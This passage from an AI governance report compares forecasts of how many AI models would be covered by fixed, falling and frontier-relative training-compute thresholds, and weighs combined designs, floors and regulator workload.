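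### Forecasts of how many models a fixed number will cover

A schedule takes no work until somebody reviews it. An index needs compute figures and test scores for hundreds of models a year, and a reference model needs tests on perhaps a dozen candidates and safe storage for the original. Handling the models above the threshold is probably a much larger job, so the regulator's workload depends mostly on how many there are.

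Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number to the end of 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers spend 30 to 40 percent of it on training models they release. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of 10 of the year's largest took about 90 percent of it. They draw models at random until they have used up the compute, and repeat this 1,000 times. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

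| Models covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

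Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90 percent interval. This is limited evidence, since they had fitted the model to data from the same years. A list that Epoch AI compiled up to about mid-2025 is better evidence. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, while the model's forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 (32 to 64). Many of the list's compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

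The growth rate is the assumption most open to doubt. Kumar and Manning give three-quarters of the weight to a forecast of 3.4-fold growth a year and a quarter to the 6.3-fold yearly growth seen from 2017 to 2023. The 3.4-fold forecast assumes that the stock of chips grows 2.25-fold a year and that AI developers use a larger share of it each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That fits the assumption about the stock, but the share can't keep rising for long, so the later forecasts may be somewhat high.

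Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes a public tool that projects the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then uses the historical pattern to place other models below it. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and 528 in the aggressive one, with a $1 trillion cluster. When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, it missed the 2024 counts by 5 models on average.

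The two forecasts are close for the start of 2027 (24 and 30) and then diverge. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so neither independently confirms the other. Erben and colleagues made their own projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with intervals running from 25 to 2,007.

A given law would not cover every model in these counts. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that the EU won't regulate models offered only in China but might regulate companies that modify somebody else's model.

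### How a falling number changes the count

Nobody seems to have forecast how many models a falling threshold would cover, but Kumar and Manning's figures allow a rough estimate. Subtracting their medians for 2027 from those for 2028 gives 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and 48 above 10^25, so a threshold ten times lower adds only 14 models. In their model, each tenfold range of training run sizes gets about a tenth of the total compute of the range above it, so each range contains roughly the same number of models.

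That is hard to believe for small models, because the database includes models that are widely cited, widely used, expensive or historically important, and most small models are none of these. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate.

Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. With the stronger of their two corrections, they forecast 58 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and 160 above 10^25. The published results for the milder correction are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for an unrelated assumption. The next table applies the worked example's January 2029 thresholds to the models forecast for 2028, the last year of the forecast. The figures below 10^25 FLOP are extrapolated from the same patterns.

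| Threshold | FLOP | New models, main forecast | New models, more small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at its starting value | 10^26 | 34 | 58 |
| Preset schedule | 1.25 × 10^25 | 47 | about 145 |
| Index, a year late | 1.1 × 10^25 | 47 | about 150 |
| Reference model, k = 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 50 | about 190 |
| Constant-capability level | 3.3 × 10^24 | 55 | about 250 |

The uncertainty about small models matters more than the choice of design. If the main forecast is right, a regulator could follow the constant-capability level by handling about 20 more models a year than under a fixed threshold. If the corrected forecast is right, it would need to handle more than four times as many, and an inaccurate schedule would leave it with about a hundred fewer.

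Even the corrected figures could be too low. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its projection because there is little evidence of how it affects investment. If more developers use better algorithms to train smaller models instead of more capable ones, more models will be in the range that a falling threshold reaches.

The EU's staffing gives a rough idea of how many models a regulator can handle. Its unit for the most capable models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that cites Politico. The unit received its enforcement powers in August 2026, after going without a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. It could probably read 250 notifications a year, but it couldn't evaluate that many models thoroughly.

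### Thresholds that follow the frontier instead

Kumar and Manning's last row suggests a way to keep the workload steady. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, says the 10^26 FLOP threshold should rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. A frontier-relative threshold would make this adjustment by rule.

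Kumar and Manning suggest one way to run it. At the start of each quarter, the regulator looks up the largest model so far, and for the next three months the law covers any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, so such a threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP or a little above. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year up to 2028, but the same rule would have given less steady counts in the past, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

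Other definitions don't rely on comparison with a single run. Epoch AI's database counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Erben and colleagues suggest following the general trend of large runs, which is more robust than following the largest one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, defines the frontier with a 12-month cut-off. It concedes that time-based definitions have problems, and suggests that these help explain why regulators more often choose compute, revenue or spending. It recommends that any law leave room to change whichever definition it adopts.

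As Erben and colleagues warn, a frontier-relative threshold can surprise developers, but mostly in their favor. For example, if the largest run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of it is 2 × 10^26. If a company then announces a run of 8 × 10^27, the next quarter's threshold rises to 8 × 10^26, and a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 is no longer covered. A cut to a falling threshold instead brings in developers that expected to be exempt.

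A frontier-relative threshold does not track a fixed level of capability. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, one that starts at 10^26 FLOP will be nearly 6,000 times the constant-capability level in the worked example by January 2030. Kumar and Manning leave the choice between the two open, because it depends on whether a model's risk comes from the compute behind it or from its distance to the frontier.

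### Combining the designs

Each falling design has a different weakness, so it makes sense to use one to offset the weakness of another. The table uses the worked example's figures to show the ratio of the threshold to the constant-capability level on each 1 January under three combinations.

| Combination | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, corrected by an index in January 2029 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
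| Index with no cut larger than fourfold | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Index audited by a reference model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

**A schedule corrected by an index.** The threshold falls according to a table in the law, and every two or three years a public body resets it to match measured progress. In the example, the body uses data up to September 2028, finds that the compute needed has fallen about 17-fold since January 2027, and resets the threshold to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The schedule then continues at its old rate. This halves the error in 2029 and 2030. Developers know every threshold in advance between corrections, but the correction itself cuts the threshold sixfold with a few weeks' notice, unless the law delays it.

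The example assumes perfect measurement, but with three years of data on about 330 models a year, a body could measure the annual factor only to within a factor of about 2.7 either way. Over three years that margin compounds to a factor of about 20. The schedule in the example is only 4 times too high after three years, so the body couldn't tell the error from noise. If a clause required a correction whenever measured progress differed from the schedule by more than a factor of 3, it would trigger one almost half the time even if the schedule were exactly right. Reducing the three-year margin to a factor of 4 would take about 1,500 models a year with known compute and test scores. Unless reporting duties produce that much data, an index is a poor way to correct a schedule.

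A re-estimated index can be combined with a limit on each cut. If no cut can be more than fourfold, the cuts in 2028 and 2029 are unaffected, but the tenfold cut due in January 2030 shrinks to fourfold. The threshold is then 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^24. If the law carries the remainder over and progress returns to threefold a year, the threshold catches up with the unlimited index in January 2034. In return for the slower fall, developers know in January 2028 that the threshold can't be below 2.1 × 10^24 two years later. The limit also protects them from measurement errors, which matters more than protection from real progress if the data are as poor as they are now.

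**Using a reference model to correct an index.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a system that could pause AI development worldwide, argues against using capability tests as the trigger because no set of tests can account for every risk. But it recommends them for calibrating a compute threshold over time. A reference model can calibrate an index in this way. Whenever a published run matches M with less compute than the index, the regulator lowers the index to that run's compute.

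In January 2029 the index is at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but someone has matched M with 6.7 × 10^24. The regulator lowers the threshold to 6.7 × 10^24, which reduces the error from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 2. A year later the index is at 1.1 × 10^24 and the least compute anyone has used to match M is 2.2 × 10^24, so the regulator uses the index unchanged.

A genuine match proves that the index is too high, but an index below the lowest match may be right, so the audit is a poor check on an index that falls too fast. The law could guard against that by stopping further cuts once the index is below, say, a quarter of the lowest match. The regulator also has to maintain both systems, and developers get less notice, since a single published model can now change the threshold.

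The same audit would also work with a preset schedule. On the example's figures, a schedule that the regulator lowers to the lowest match would be 1.1, 2.0 and 2.0 times too high. That is nearly as good as the schedule corrected by a perfect index, and it would not need hundreds of compute figures. The published table would give developers an upper limit on every future threshold. This is probably the most practical combination for a regulator with little data, provided that companies keep publishing efficient models.

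Any of the three designs can have a floor. In the example, the constant-capability level reaches 10^24 FLOP in February 2030. The index and the reference model would reach that floor at the January 2031 update, and the preset schedule, which falls in yearly steps, would reach it a year later. If progress stays at threefold a year, a floor of 10^24 will be 8 times too high by January 2032, and the error will keep growing.

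This is worth accepting because smaller training runs are harder to police. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand H100s about a month, while one of 10^21 takes a single H100 the same time. *The Closing Window* puts the end of compute-based governance at about the point where a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Officials would lose track of most runs long before that, and a duty they can't enforce mainly burdens honest developers.

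A floor also limits the workload. In Kumar and Manning's 2028 forecast with more small models, a floor of 10^25 FLOP would keep the number of new models covered to about 160 a year, and a floor of 10^24 to about 400. The level of the floor may matter more than the choice of design. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the constant-capability level reaches 10^24 after two years. From then on, every design with that floor should produce the same threshold. To keep covering that capability once it takes less compute than the floor, legislators need another instrument, such as the power to designate individual models.

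A law can combine a frontier-relative threshold with a falling one and attach different duties to each. Developers above the frontier-relative threshold would have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and submit to inspection. Those between the two thresholds would only have to notify the regulator and report a few test results. Kumar and Manning say governments can cope with growing numbers of models either by placing lighter duties on less risky ones or by excluding some altogether.

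In January 2030 the upper threshold would be 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the lower one would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it followed the constant-capability level. About 15 new models a year would face the full duties. Roughly 55 more would fall between the two thresholds in the main forecast, and hundreds would in a forecast with more small models. The regulator could evaluate the few large models thoroughly and still know who has the older capabilities.

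The drawback is that a model with the capability that worried legislators in 2027 gets only the light duties by 2030, which is reasonable only if society has adapted to the capability. Legislators could keep the full duties for any model below the upper threshold if its reported results show a dangerous capability, but the regulator would then have to check those results, which brings back much of the work that the upper threshold was supposed to save.
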